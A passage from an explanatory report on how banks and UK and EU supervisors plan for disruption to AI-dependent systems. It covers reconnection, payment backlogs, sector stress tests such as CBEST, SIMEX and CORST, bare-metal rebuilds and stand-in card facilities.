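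Cutting a link may take minutes, but reconnecting requires other banks' trust. They will want to know what failed, when it began, whether anyone altered payment records, and who outside the bank has checked the repair. A bank can prepare a standard statement answering these questions and agree with its main partners what evidence they would accept. Otherwise, banks could each wait for another to reconnect first. The 2024 stress test simulated a loss of connection to the system that settles trades in UK government debt. It led the sector to publish guidance on how firms should consider disconnection.

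Reconnecting the system also releases a backlog of payments. If the bank has six hours of payments waiting and can process 20% more than its usual volume, it will need 30 hours to catch up. A fraud model may wrongly flag this surge as an attack because payments arrive at unusual times and in unusual numbers. Staff should therefore release the backlog in stages, starting with a few test payments, and decide beforehand whether the returning model may block payments or only flag them for review. The exercise should continue until the backlog has cleared.

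The organisers can then measure how long staff took to notice the first errors, how many large payments met the deadline and how many genuine customers the bank refused. Between full exercises, the bank can run a smaller drill by applying the simple rules to 1% of live payments for an hour. This would cover about 4,200 payments and flag about 125. Thirteen reviewers could clear these in an hour, and any customer wrongly delayed would soon get an answer.

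### How this differs from existing tests

Supervisors already require or encourage several kinds of test, most of which begin with an attack. In CBEST, the Bank of England's scheme for important firms, specialists imitate real attackers and try to break into a firm's live systems. The EU's threat-led penetration testing under DORA is similar. Firms that the authorities select must normally undergo it at least every three years. It covers live systems that support critical or important functions, and can include suppliers' systems.

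These tests show whether attackers can get in and whether defenders notice. They could reveal a weakness in an AI security system, for instance if it fails to detect the testers for weeks. But testers try not to interrupt live services, so a bank can do well on the tests without learning whether it could operate for a day without its AI.

The UK's two sector-wide exercises, both held every two years, are closer to the exercise described above. SIMEX brings together about 40 of the most important firms, including the companies that run payment and settlement systems, to work through a realistic crisis with the authorities. In CORST, a voluntary stress test, firms report how they would respond to a scenario in which their controls have already failed. CORST is a desk exercise, so a firm can describe a fallback without switching it on. The Bank acknowledges in its speech that plans can work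 very differently in practice than on paper.

The first CORST, in 2022, examined corrupted data in a UK retail payment system, a case in which the service runs but gives wrong results. Two of the lessons were that firms need to test their contingency plans together with payment systems, and that banks could offer credit so that customers could keep making purchases. A bank could also offer credit if a faulty model froze customers' accounts on payday.

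In 2026 SIMEX and CORST share the same scenario, a global disruption at a cloud provider. A bank that runs its AI and its staff login on that cloud could learn how much it would lose at once. A report will give the industry SIMEX's findings, and the Financial Policy Committee plans to publish the main themes from CORST in summer 2027. UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks, noted in July that the Bank of England was also considering AI scenarios for CBEST and for STAR-FS, a related scheme.

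### What the authorities are asking for

Andrew Bailey, who is governor of the Bank of England and also chairs the Financial Stability Board, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank heads in a letter that the board released on 31 August 2026 (FSB, 2026). He called cyber risk from frontier AI the most immediate concern for financial stability. CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets* quotes his advice that firms prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". He also wanted firms to be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal". The letter creates no rules, but the FSB said it was considering what steps it could take.

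In a bare-metal rebuild, engineers start with empty computers and install the operating system, programs and data from copies they know to be clean, because an attacker may have hidden something in the old systems. If a bank has 2,000 servers, each takes three hours to rebuild and check, and engineers can handle 40 at a time, the work takes 150 hours, or more than six days. Rebuilding the 100 servers that payments need most would take about nine hours. The bank therefore needs a list that sets the rebuild order, with the staff login and the simple fraud rules before the AI.

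When an AI model runs on a supplier's computers, the bank can rebuild its own software, thresholds and instructions for using the model, but not the model itself. The bank may therefore still need its fallback after the rebuild.

In its July report, the Bank of England asked whether firms' current ability to recover is still good enough. It gave two examples of what authorities might expect of the systems behind the most critical services: a bare-metal rebuild in an isolated environment, and a "stand-in facility" that delivers a minimum level of service. It also asked whether firms should plan more of their recovery together. The Bank and the PRA plan to consider frontier AI in a consultation on managing cyber and technology risk. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls in the EU in December for authorities to develop "quick and dirty"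 answers.

For card payments, a stand-in facility could hold each customer's balance from the night before and approve purchases up to £100 a day. If 5 million customers used it and 1% of them overspent by £50 each, the bank would be owed £2.5 million, much less than the cost of refusing every card for a day. The facility would need simple rules and its own cloud and login, or it could fail along with the system it replaced. Banks could save money by sharing one, but it would have to be large enough for all of them to use on the same day, and a fault could leave them all without a fallback.
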